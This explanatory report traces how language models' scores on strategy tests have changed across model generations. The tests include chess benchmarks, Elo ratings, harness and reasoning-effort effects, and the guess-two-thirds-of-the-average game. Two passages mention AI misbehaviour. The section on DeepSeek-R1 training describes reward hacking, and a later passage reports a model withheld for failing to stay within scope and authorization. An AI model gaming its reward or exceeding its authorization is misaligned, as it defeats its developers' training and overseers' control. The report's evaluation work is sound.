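# How Language Models' Measured Skill at Strategy and Negotiation Has Changed Across Generations

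## The models, the tests and the scores being compared

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. It can continue a story, answer a question or, with a suitable prompt, propose a chess move, a selling price or a reply to an ultimatum. Strategic skill is the ability to choose well when the result also depends on other people's choices. Since GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers have tried to measure this skill in language models using small games from economics textbooks, chess, poker, haggling over prices and imaginary wars. The trend in the scores matters because, if it continued for long enough, it might lead to advisers better than the best human strategists. The trend needs careful interpretation because the models, the tests and the software around the tests all changed over the same years.

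### The sequence of models

A model generation is one in a developer's series of releases, such as OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-3, released in 2020, continued whatever text it received. Chat models followed, and OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public in November 2022. It ran on GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. People compared answers, a second program learned to predict their preferences, and OpenAI then trained the model to give answers that this program rated highly. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. For the next year and a half, the leading models, including GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 family and Meta's Llama 3, were broadly the same kind of chat model. They answered more or less immediately unless the prompt asked them to show their working.

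Developers use reinforcement learning to train a reasoning model, by contrast, to write out a long chain of working before it answers. OpenAI previewed o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released o3 that April. OpenAI followed in August 2025 with GPT-5, which offered both quick answers and long reasoning under one name.

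The frontier models of late 2026 all have settings for reasoning effort, which control how much working the model may write. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Google presented Gemini 4 Carbon as its strongest model on 28 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon*, 2026) and opened it to developers and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026). It introduced a cheaper model, Gemini 4 Neon, on 18 November (Kavukcuoglu, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). OpenAI introduced GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, describing it as a frontier model for the hardest projects (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). On a general index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with every model at its highest effort, Fable 5.2 scored 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi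 News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). The more specific launch results in the same article cover office work, scientific computing, code and 3D design, but not negotiation or crisis decisions, so a high place on such an index is weak evidence about strategy.

Models with the same release number can differ in ability. GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's cheaper model for everyday work, shares its number with GPT-6.2 Astra, but Mynavi News gives it 57 on the index, the same score as September's GPT-6 Astra. Comparing September's Astra with November's Sol would therefore give the false impression that OpenAI had made no progress. A fair comparison uses models of similar size, or of similar price if the developer keeps the size secret. Two names can also refer to the same underlying model, as with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, though Anthropic puts stronger cybersecurity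 and biology safeguards on Fable. The Astra line also has a gap because OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the model fell short of the company's standards for "staying within scope and authorization", which concerns conduct more than ability.

### How reinforcement learning makes a reasoning model

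Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. OpenAI has not published its full method for o1, but DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained its own model. DeepSeek started with the untuned version of DeepSeek-V3 and gave it questions in mathematics, coding and logic, whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, with no human-written reasoning to copy. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another, of equal weight, for putting the working and the answer in the required places. The algorithm then scored each attempt against its group by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If all 16 attempts have the right format and four are correct, each correct attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The algorithm then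 adjusts the model to make the word choices in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely, within a limit on how far one update can go.

Over 10,400 training steps, the model's written reasoning grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and began to include checks and new attempts. Its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built the released version in several stages, using example conversations, more reinforcement learning and some ordinary imitation of good answers. The last stage added rewards from programs trained to predict which answers people would find helpful or harmless. DeepSeek used these rewards only in the final 400 of that stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use encouraged reward hacking,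 in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. Training therefore rewarded correct answers, correct format, and helpful and harmless behavior, and a reasoning model may differ from its predecessor in any of these. Bargaining and war games are not among the subjects with checkable answers listed in the paper. If R1 does better at them than DeepSeek-V3, the improvement has probably carried over from training on other tasks.

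### Four kinds of test

Matrix games are the simplest kind. Two players each pick an option without seeing the other's pick, and a table fixes the points. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, shown here with player A's points first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Mutual defection is the only one in this table. A player who switches from it to cooperation drops from 1 point to 0. Mutual cooperation gives both players more points, but it is not an equilibrium because either player could defect and get 5 instead of 3.

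John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and options has at least one equilibrium, though it may require players to choose at random. An equilibrium can therefore serve as a correct answer to a matrix game, but many games have several, and equilibrium play is not always the most profitable. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each option at random a third of the time. This breaks even on average against every opponent, including one who always plays rock and would lose every round to paper. When the same two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma over many rounds, cooperating can earn more than constant defection. Researchers therefore have to choose whether to score a player on its own points, the joint total or closeness to equilibrium, and a model can improve on one of these measures while getting worse on another.

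Results in board and card games are less open to dispute because the rules determine who has won. Google gave this as a reason for using games in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which announced Kaggle Game Arena, a public platform where language models play one another. In chess, nothing is hidden and every game must end, so each position has a best move in principle. Nobody has solved the whole game, so researchers use a chess engine such as Stockfish, which plays far better than any human, as the reference. An engine can also be an opponent of adjustable strength, as in *LLM CHESS* (2025), so researchers can make the test harder as models improve. Skill is harder to measure in poker, because good play involves bluffing at random in the right proportions and the luck of the cards hides skill until the players have completed a great many hands.

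Results from such games usually end up as an Elo rating, a number for playing strength. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, the expected score of A is

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. When A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. After each game a player's rating moves by $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the actual score, $E$ the expected one and $K$ a constant that sets the speed of adjustment. With $K$ = 20, a favourite who is 400 points ahead gains fewer than 2 points by winning and loses about 18 by being beaten.

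Elo ratings can be compared only within one pool of players, and only the gap between them has meaning. Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, publishes Elo ratings that reflect voters' preferences rather than games won. ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists Gemini 4 Carbon at 1527 points on Arena's general board and 1769 on its web development board for the last week of November. The Elo formula would convert that gap into a win rate of about 80% for the model against itself, which is meaningless because the two ratings come from separate pools. Likewise, a chess rating based only on games among language models cannot be compared with a human player's rating until the two pools share some opponents.

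Negotiation tests usually concern a price. If a buyer would pay up to 100 and the seller would accept 60, the surplus is 40, and a sale at 90 gives the seller 30 of it and the buyer 10. No price between 60 and 100 is the correct one. Some results are plainly errors, for example selling at 55. When the talks cover several issues, such as price, delivery date and warranty, an observer can also check whether another deal would have left one side better off and the other no worse. Beyond these checks, how well a negotiator did depends on the measure. A hard bargainer who takes 80% of the surplus but closes only half of the deals averages 40% of what was available, while a milder one who takes half the surplus and closes 95% of the deals averages 47.5%. Counting only the share won in completed deals would rank the hard bargainer first.

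In a crisis simulation, the model plays the leader of a state, or an adviser to one, and each turn chooses from an escalation ladder, a list of actions ordered from concession to all-out war. Researchers record how far up the ladder it climbs and how often it resorts to nuclear weapons. These numbers don't measure skill, because backing down may prevent a war or invite a worse one, and the simulation includes only the consequences its designers wrote into it. Some designers add a goal, such as holding territory, so that a model can win, but only under their assumptions about how the world works. Researchers can also compare a model's choices with those of human experts. Agreement shows that the model resembles the experts but can't show that it is better than they are.

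### Rule-following, judgment and disposition

Scores from all four kinds of test combine rule-following, judgment and disposition. Rule-following means making legal moves or offers in the required format, whatever their quality. Judgment is how well a model chooses among the legal options. Disposition is what a model tends to do, such as cooperate or escalate, as distinct from its skill at reaching a goal.

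A higher score on a negotiation test can come from fewer formatting errors, better judgment or a change in disposition. In a hypothetical test, a model plays the seller in 100 sales talks and is scored by the average share of the surplus it wins, with zero for every talk that ends without a deal. An older model closes 60 deals and takes half of the surplus in each, so it scores 0.30. Its successor scores 0.45. Perhaps the software rejected 30 of the older model's offers because they were in the wrong format, and the successor no longer makes that mistake. It would then close 90 deals on the same even terms and score 0.45 without bargaining any better. Alternatively, the successor may still close 60 deals but take three quarters of the surplus in each because it has become better at judging from the buyer's replies how high it can go. The older model might also have had this ability but been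 inclined to split the surplus evenly, an inclination that later training weakened. The results would be the same whether judgment or disposition had changed, with 60 deals at three quarters of the surplus each.

Counting rejected offers is enough to show the change in rule-following. To distinguish judgment from disposition, researchers can instruct the older model to get the best price it can. If its share then rises to three quarters, the model probably already had the skill. This check is imperfect because the instruction may also hint at tactics.

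A model may also have read about the exact position it faces. Google warns that, on tests in general, a model trained on the internet may be remembering answers rather than solving problems. *LLM CHESS* argues that chess has too many possible positions to memorise. This is persuasive for the middle of a game but less so for the opening moves, which are the same in thousands of published games.

### Harness, opponent and reasoning effort

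The harness consists of the prompts given to a model and the software that shows it the state of the game, accepts its moves and enforces the rules. Differences between harnesses can affect scores more than differences between models. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of proposing an illegal move on each turn. If one illegal move forfeits the game, the model gets through 40 turns about 45% of the time. If the harness allows a second try on each turn, and the two tries are independent, the figure is about 98%. A research team that tested an old model under the strict rule and a new model under the lenient one would report a large advance even if the two models were identical. Google publishes the code of the Game Arena harnesses, so outsiders can at least check for such differences.

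A model's score depends just as much on its opponents. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1200 is expected to score 0.91 against opponents rated 800, 0.50 against opponents rated 1200 and 0.09 against opponents rated 1600. Where models play only one another, a model's win rate will fall as stronger models join, even if its own play hasn't changed. The contest format also affects results. Google opened Game Arena with a knockout among eight models, in which one unlucky game can eliminate a strong player, but based the official ranking on more than a hundred matches between every pair.

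Reasoning effort is the easiest of these to overlook, because one model name covers several settings. Arena lists the settings separately, and ITHome reports that Gemini 4 Neon at its "xHigh" setting has just replaced the same model at "High" on the web development board. Many comparisons set GPT-4o, which answers immediately, against a recent model at full effort. The two models differ in generation, type of training and amount of reasoning, so the gap in their scores cannot be attributed to any one of these.

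The better experiment runs the old and new models through the same harness, against the same opponents and at a stated level of effort, but this is not always possible. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), users cannot switch off reasoning in Claude Fable 5.2, so nobody can test how it would play without reasoning. Developers also retire older models, and the same guide gives 9 November 2027 as the earliest retirement date for Fable 5.2. Once a developer retires a model with private weights, outside researchers can no longer run it in a new harness and have to rely on scores collected while it was available.

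## Obeying the rules and choosing good moves: evidence from chess

In chess, a program can check whether a move is legal and an engine can grade how good it is, so researchers can measure rule-following and judgment separately in the same game. *LLM CHESS*, which appeared in December 2025, does this for more models than any earlier test and covers models released up to April 2025.

Each turn starts with a prompt telling the model that it is a professional chess player with the black pieces and must reply with one of three actions. The action `get_current_board` returns the board drawn in text characters, and `get_legal_moves` lists every legal move. To play a move, the model writes `make_move` and the starting and ending squares, as in "e7e5". It has ten exchanges with the software per turn and three attempts at each exchange to give a reply the software accepts. If it runs out of either,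 it loses the game. The model starts each turn without a record of earlier moves. A game that reaches 100 moves by each side is a draw.

Each model first played 30 games against an opponent that picks at random from the legal moves. Anyone with reasonable chess skills beats such an opponent easily, as Saplin, a co-author of the paper, pointed out when he began the project in 2024. None of the language models in his early results won a game. The later results, averaged over 29 non-reasoning and 15 reasoning models, look quite different for the reasoning models:

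| Average share of games | Non-reasoning | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Lost through instruction failures | 71.9% | 24.4% |
| Lost by checkmate | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Drawn | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| Won by checkmate | 0.7% | 45.4% |

Most of the instruction failures came from how the models wrote their replies rather than from the rules of chess. Across a wider set of 76 models, the software could find no valid action in about 123 replies per 1,000 moves, typically because the reply was too wordy or in the wrong format. The models also made about 75 illegal moves per 1,000. Some models chose illegal moves just after the software had sent them the list of legal ones.

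### Dividing the gain between rules and play

To win, a model has to get through the game without an instruction failure and also deliver checkmate. Its win rate is therefore a product,

$$w = c \times q$$

where $c$ is the share of games it completes and $q$ is the share of completed games it wins. The non-reasoning models completed 28.1% of their games and won 0.7/28.1 of those, or about 2.5%. The reasoning models completed 75.6% and won about 60% of those. Combining each completion rate with each standard of play gives four win rates:

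| | Non-reasoning play | Reasoning play |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-reasoning completion rate** | 0.7% | 16.9% |
| **Reasoning completion rate** | 1.9% | 45.4% |

Better completion alone would have added about 1 percentage point to the non-reasoning models' win rate, and better play alone about 16. The actual gain was almost 45 points, so about 27 points appear only when both improve. The share of the gain attributed to rule-following therefore depends on which improvement is counted first, and neither order is more correct. Completion accounts for 3% of the gain if it is counted first and 64% if it is counted after better play.

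The non-reasoning models' 0.7% win rate is about six wins in 870 games, so a few lucky games would change $q$ a good deal. The averages also hide large differences between models. Among the reasoning models, o3 at medium effort won all 30 of its games and DeepSeek-R1 won seven. The averages leave out another 35 models that lost every game because they failed to follow instructions, including a few reasoning models such as QwQ-32B. Counting them would make both groups look worse at following instructions.

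Completed games are also a selected sample. A model that checkmates quickly has fewer turns in which to make a formatting error that ends the game, so its completed games may make its play look better than it is. Models that almost never finish a game contribute almost nothing to $q$, and nobody knows how they would have played.

One experiment in the paper gives a partial check. The researchers let DeepSeek-R1 propose actions alongside a weaker chat model, and a chat model from the GPT-4.1 family, which follows instructions well, wrote the final reply. With this help, every game ran to its end. Counting a draw as half a win, R1's score against the random mover rose from 32.3% to 62.9%. R1 had scored 77% in the 13 games it completed alone, so those games were probably easier than average for it, although the weaker models' suggestions may also have lowered the quality of play. Gemini 2.5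 Pro showed no such drop, scoring 76% in the games it completed alone and 78.9% with the same kind of help.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet allows a cleaner comparison because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. With reasoning off, it lost five of 42 games through instruction failures and won two. With reasoning on, it completed all 37 of its games and won nine. The model already followed instructions fairly well, and nearly all of the gain came from better play. By the same arithmetic, perfect completion alone would have raised its win rate only from 4.8% to 5.4%, while better play alone would have raised it to about 21%.

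### Two separate steps in OpenAI's models

In OpenAI's series, rule-following and quality of play improved at different times. The table uses the paper's fuller results, which include extra games for some models, and again counts a draw as half a win. The rest of each row is losses by checkmate.

| Model | Version date | Games | Instruction failures | Draws | Wins | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
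| GPT-3.5 Turbo (each of four versions) | 2023–24 | 30 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 33 | 0% | 91% | 0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 30 | 0% | 93% | 0% | 46.7% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 30 | 10% | 43% | 47% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | 71 | 0% | 87% | 4% | 47.9% |
| o1 (medium effort) | December 2024 | 40 | 0% | 18% | 83% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 44 | 0% | 93% | 0% | 46.6% |
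| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 80 | 1% | 85% | 1% | 43.8% |
| o3 (medium effort) | April 2025 | 48 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the score rose from zero to nearly 50%, but the number of wins stayed at zero. The whole improvement came from following instructions. The chat models that followed over the next two years were no better at winning. The clearest case is GPT-4o, which broke no rules in its 30 games for the main comparison but drew 90% of them, won one and lost two. It usually shuffled pieces until the move limit ended the game. Judging by its losses to checkmate, GPT-4 defended itself about as well as a player choosing moves at random. It lost this way in 9% of its games, and Saplin found that a random mover playing black loses to another random mover in 10.5%.

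Reasoning models were the first to win. GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3 came out in the same week of April 2025, so the difference between their results has more to do with the type of model than with its release date.

### The quality of single moves

Wins against a random mover are a coarse measure, so the team also had Stockfish evaluate the positions before and after each move. Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, and a formula from the chess site Lichess converts an advantage of $x$ centipawns into a chance of winning:

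$$W = \frac{100}{1 + e^{-0.00368x}}$$

A player has a 50% chance of winning from an even position and about 59% with a one-pawn lead. A blunder is a move that lowers this chance by at least 30 percentage points. From an even position, that means giving away the equivalent of nearly four pawns.

GPT-4.1-mini, a non-reasoning model, blundered on 31.3% of its moves. o4-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released two days after GPT-4.1-mini, blundered on 4.2% at medium effort. It played Stockfish's top move 19.5% of the time, compared with 4.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. Both models could get a list of legal moves, so these gaps are strong evidence that o4-mini chose better among them.

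The size of the gap is less certain because each model played its own games. The formula for winning chances flattens when one side is far ahead. A player leading by ten pawns has a 97.5% chance of winning and can lose about eight pawns' worth of advantage before the loss counts as a blunder. A stronger model spends more time in such positions when its opponent moves at random, so its blunder rate understates its errors.

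Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids this problem by giving every model the same 100 positions. Epoch AI generated them by playing six random moves for each side and then letting Stockfish continue at a randomly chosen strength. It searched these games for positions with a single best move that the weakened Stockfish had missed, and discarded those where the answer was an obvious capture. The positions appear in no other source, so the answers can't have been in a model's training data. When the test came out in December 2025, the best frontier model solved fewer than 40% of the puzzles.

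Five human players, four with US federation ratings between 1700 and 2400 and one with an online rating of 2000, each tried 20 of the puzzles. They solved 40%, 47%, 50%, 75% and 75%, mostly in a few minutes per puzzle. AI models score an average of 5.4 points lower on this sample than on the full set, so it was slightly harder. The human percentages are rough because each person tried so few puzzles, but they suggest that the best models of late 2025 were worse at choosing moves than good club players.

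Even here, rule-following affected some of the scores. An outside audit in October 2026 found that several Claude configurations often reached their word limit without submitting a move, and that the test had marked these cases as wrong answers. In a new version of the test that month, Epoch AI asks a model that reaches the limit to submit its best move immediately. Scores remained broadly similar, but Epoch AI warns against exact comparisons with the old ones.

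### Reasoning effort and the wording of the prompt

Reasoning effort affected scores against a chess engine's weakest setting more than the choice between two successive small OpenAI models did. The scores in the table are from *LLM CHESS*, and each is based on 27 to 40 games.

| Score against the engine's lowest level | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 10.6% | 39.5% | 67.7% |
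| o4-mini (April 2025) | 30.3% | 53.8% | 61.1% |

Moving from o3-mini to o4-mini adds about 20 points at low effort, 14 at medium and none at high. Raising o3-mini's effort from low to high adds 57 points. Comparing o3-mini at high effort with o4-mini at low effort would therefore make OpenAI's newer model look much worse.

The extra effort takes more computing and time. On average, o4-mini wrote about 680 tokens per move at low effort and 5,700 at high. At high effort it also failed to answer within ten minutes in six of 33 attempted games. Running several copies in parallel helped less than letting one copy write more. When three low-effort copies of o4-mini made suggestions to a medium-effort copy, the combination did slightly better than the medium-effort copy alone, and five copies did slightly worse than three.

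Simplifying the prompt could raise scores about as much as increasing reasoning effort. When the researchers put the board and the legal moves directly in the prompt and left `make_move` as the only action, o4-mini's score against the random mover at low effort rose from 73.3% to 96.7%. Under the original prompt, raising its effort from low to high increased its score from 70.9% to 96.1% in the fuller results. Grok 3 Mini, a reasoning model from xAI, gained only 10 points from the simpler prompt.

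Changing how the harness shows the board made a difference for o4-mini but hardly any for Grok 3 Mini. Replacing the drawing with FEN, a standard one-line code for a chess position, raised o4-mini's score to 95.0% and Grok 3 Mini's only from 61.7% to 63.3%. When the researchers kept the FEN board but removed the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini fell to 36.7% and o4-mini to 86.7%, so Grok had been relying on the list much more. Adding the earlier moves of the game cut o4-mini's blunder rate from 11.2% to 1.6% but raised its score by only 3 points. Each variant was tested on 30 games, so luck can easily shift a score by several points, but the largest changes are too big to be explained by luck, and they come from the same models at the same effort.

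### Ratings from o3 to the models of late 2026

*LLM CHESS* tested its strongest models against Dragon 1 instead of the random mover. Dragon 1 is an engine whose makers match each level to a rating on the website Chess.com. Level 1 corresponds to about 250, and each further level adds 125. The paper estimated a rating of 758 for o3 at low effort, compared with an average of 611 among the site's users and a rating of 2839 for its highest-rated player, the former world champion Magnus Carlsen.

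The individual results don't fit a single rating well. Against level 1, o3 scored 81.8%, which by the Elo formula implies a rating of about 510. Its 71.9% against level 5, an opponent rated 750, implies about 910. o3's score barely changed over the first five levels, rather than falling steadily, and then dropped to 3.0% at level 10. Something other than the engine's strength, perhaps the limit on game length, may have lowered o3's scores against the weaker levels.

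Other tests gave o3 much higher ratings. Kaggle Game Arena held its opening chess knockout in August 2025. According to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*, o3 won 4–0 in every round, beating Kimi K2, o4-mini and, in the final, xAI's Grok 4. The models played the games for the longer ranking using text alone, with no chess tools and no software to check their moves in advance. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* lists estimated human ratings of 1686 for o3 and 1395 for Grok 4.

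A small independent project, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, rates o3 at 1334. The three ratings for o3 (758, 1334 and 1686) each come from a different harness and a different pool of opponents.

The Lichess-based list is useful because it covers models from 2022 to November 2026 on one scale. It ties the scale to engines with fixed ratings, including Maia, a program trained to imitate human players of a given strength. It also records how often a model's first attempt at a move is legal. A model gets one more try after an illegal move and forfeits the game if that is illegal too. These are the main OpenAI models on the list, with the top-rated Gemini for comparison:

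| Model | Released | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | −500 | −588 to −412 | 299 | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 | −82 to 95 | 204 | 86.9% |
| GPT-4o | November 2024 | −53 | −141 to 35 | 211 | 83.5% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 148 | 33 to 262 | 83 | 92.9% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 | 1079 to 1589 | 27 | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (high effort) | December 2025 | 1072 | 882 to 1261 | 62 | 99.7% |
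| GPT-5.5 (high effort) | April 2026 | 378 | 258 to 498 | 38 | 97.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high effort) | July 2026 | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | 98.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high effort) | September 2026 | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 99.5% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium effort) | November 2026 | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 99.8% |

A random mover has a fixed rating of 400 on this list, well above GPT-4. Forfeits help explain the gap, because a random mover never forfeits. If GPT-4 has a 13.1% chance of an illegal move on each try and the two tries are independent, it forfeits on about 1.7% of its turns and gets through 40 turns without forfeiting only half the time. GPT-4's low rating therefore reflects its illegal moves as much as the quality of its chess, and this is even more true of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

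Forfeits explain very little of the difference in ratings among recent models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both at high effort, make a legal move on the first attempt 99.7% of the time, yet Gemini 3 Pro's rating of 1963 is almost 900 points higher. Since both models so rarely break the rules, the gap must come from the quality of their legal moves.

Progress between releases has been uneven. GPT-5.5 is about 700 points below GPT-5.2, and their intervals are far apart. Even at its "xhigh" setting, GPT-5.5 reaches only 501. At a 97.2% legal rate it would forfeit only about 3% of 40-move games, so its moves must be worse as well. The list does not include an explanation. OpenAI may have changed the mix of training tasks in a way that hurt chess, or the model may perform poorly with this harness.

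Effort again has a large effect on some models. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 623 at medium effort, 1,340 points lower than at high effort. In February 2026, Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026) reported that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash led Kaggle's chess rankings and described a "significant performance increase" over Gemini 2.5. The Lichess-based list supports that claim, but the size of the increase depends on effort. Gemini 2.5 Pro is rated 345 on its default setting, about 280 points below Gemini 3 Pro at medium effort and about 1,600 below it at high effort. GPT-5.5, by contrast, is rated slightly higher at low effort than at high effort.

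General ability doesn't predict the order of the leading models either. Claude Fable 5.2 scores higher than Gemini 4 Carbon on Artificial Analysis's general index, but its chess rating at high effort is 1867, almost 400 points below Carbon's. Both ratings come from very few games, and their intervals just overlap. Training on chess itself could be one reason for such differences. A program can check a chess move as easily as the answer to a mathematics problem, so developers could include chess in reinforcement learning, and they have some reason to do so if they want to rank well publicly.

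The list converts Carbon's 2243 to about 2130 on the international chess federation's scale, the level of a strong club player. The conversion is rough, and human opponents might find weaknesses that the engines in the pool do not exploit. Specialised engines remain much stronger. Chessdom estimates the minimum rating for entering the Top Chess Engine Championship at 3000.

### The model that played well in 2023

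One old model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, is an exception to the usual pattern of weak chat models followed by strong reasoning models. OpenAI released it in September 2023. It is a completion model, which continues a piece of text as GPT-3 did, unlike the GPT-3.5 chat models. On 18 September Slatton (2023), a programmer who had earlier failed to get decent chess out of GPT-4, reported that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at a rating of around 1800. It beat Stockfish at a level he put at 1700, lost to the next level up, and never attempted an illegal move.

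Four days later, Carlini (2023) described a more careful trial in *Playing chess with large language models*. He gave the model a game in standard notation, with a header naming Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players, asked it to continue the text, and played the next move it wrote. The model made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand, and it beat Carlini, a casual player. GPT-4 could not get through a game against him without making several illegal moves. Many of the positions had never appeared online, so memory of whole games can't explain the results.

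Other claims at the time ranged from GPT models beating 99% of human players to their playing illegal moves all the time. Mathieu Acher tried to resolve the disagreement in *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023) by generating hundreds of games with different GPT models, prompts and engine opponents. The Lichess-based list now rates gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at 1643 based on 118 games, and 99.6% of its first attempts at a move were legal. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a chat model of the same generation from June 2023, is rated −250, almost 1,900 points lower.

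The format of the task explains at least part of this gap. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a 2023 forum post, argued that ChatGPT could play at a rating of around 1000 with the right prompt. *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now* (Willison, November 2024) summarised experiments by the blogger Dynomight, who concluded that turning a game into a chat conversation greatly reduces the quality of the moves. With enough work on the prompt, Dynomight got GPT-4o to play much closer to the old completion model's level. The chat models in *LLM CHESS* therefore probably had some chess ability that the three-action conversation failed to bring out.

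Carlini also showed that this ability is not what one would want in an adviser, because the model is predicting how the text of a game will continue and, in his words, is "not playing to win". When he started a game with a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model copied him by bringing out its own king, one of the worst replies available. He then gave it chess puzzles in two versions that led to exactly the same position, one through the moves of the real game and the other through a legal but absurd sequence. A chess engine would choose the same move in both versions, but the model did only half as well after the absurd sequence. It may have been imitating the weak players who would produce such a game, or it may have lost track of where the pieces were.

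The rating of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct does break the picture of steady progress. No other model on the list passed it until Gemini 3 Pro at high effort in November 2025, 26 months later, and it is still the highest-rated model that does not reason before it moves. The rate of improvement also depends on which model is the starting point. From GPT-3.5 Turbo at −500 in November 2022 to Gemini 4 Carbon at 2243 four years later, ratings rose by almost 700 points a year, much of it because models stopped making illegal moves. Measured from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the best rating rose by 600 points in just over three years, or about 190 a year. It did not improve at all for the first two years, then rose by 320 points with Gemini 3 Pro and by another 280 over the following twelve months.

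## Predicting what other players will do

A strong chess move is usually strong against any opponent, but in many other games the best choice depends on what the other players are about to do. A player who misjudges them can lose even if their logic is faultless. Researchers have tested how well language models predict other players in two ways. Some use a model's choices to estimate how many steps of other people's thinking it has allowed for. Others have models play games with hidden cards, secret roles or private talks, where they lose points for guessing wrong about their opponents.

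### Guessing two-thirds of the average

In the best-known test of this kind, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Players who give no thought to the others might pick anything, and their picks will average about 50. A player who expects this guesses two-thirds of 50, or about 33. One who expects everybody else to guess 33 goes down to 22, and the next step is 15. Level-k reasoning is a count of these steps. A level-k player believes that all the others are at level k − 1 and therefore guesses

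$$g_k = 50 \times \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^k$$

The guesses shrink towards 0, which is the only Nash equilibrium. If everyone picks 0, nobody can do better by changing.

Against ordinary people, 0 is a bad guess. Suppose that of ten opponents, one picks 50, six pick 33 and three pick 22. An eleventh player who picks 0 brings the average to 28.5 and the target to 19, so the players on 22 win. A level-4 guess of 10 also loses to them. The eleventh player should pick about 20, which takes only slightly more reasoning than picking 22. Winning depends on correctly estimating how far the others will reason, because a player who goes much further than they do loses, as does one who stops too soon.

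Level-k reasoning crudely assumes that all opponents are at the same level. In a refinement called the cognitive hierarchy model, a player expects a mixture of all the lower levels. A single number, τ (tau), sets the proportions and is the average number of reasoning steps in the population. For people, τ is typically about 1.5. At that value, a two-step player expects 40% of the others to guess at random and 60% to guess 33. Those guesses average 40, so the player guesses 27 instead of the 22 that level-k reasoning gives.

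In *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Lee and Kader (2024) asked six models to play the game, collected 100 independent guesses from each, and used them to estimate τ. They then changed one feature of the game at a time.

| Estimated steps (τ) | Basic game, 11 players | Number of players not given | Two players | Target is half the average | Target is four-thirds of the average |
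|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 2.39 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.87 | 1.26 | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0 |
| o1-preview | 4.38 | 3.56 | 6.97 | 2.99 | 0.80 |

Lee and Kader conclude that most of the models reasoned less deeply than people and that o1-preview reasoned more deeply. In the basic game, however, GPT-4 also reasoned more deeply than people, as did Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the estimate in the table, though not on the simpler level-k estimate. GPT-4 reasoned less deeply in every altered version than in the basic game, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in all but one, where the target was two-thirds of the median instead of the average. Leaving out the number of players barely changes the reasoning the game requires, yet it cut GPT-4's τ by about two-thirds. Economists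 have also written most about the basic version, so the chat models may have been repeating a familiar answer.

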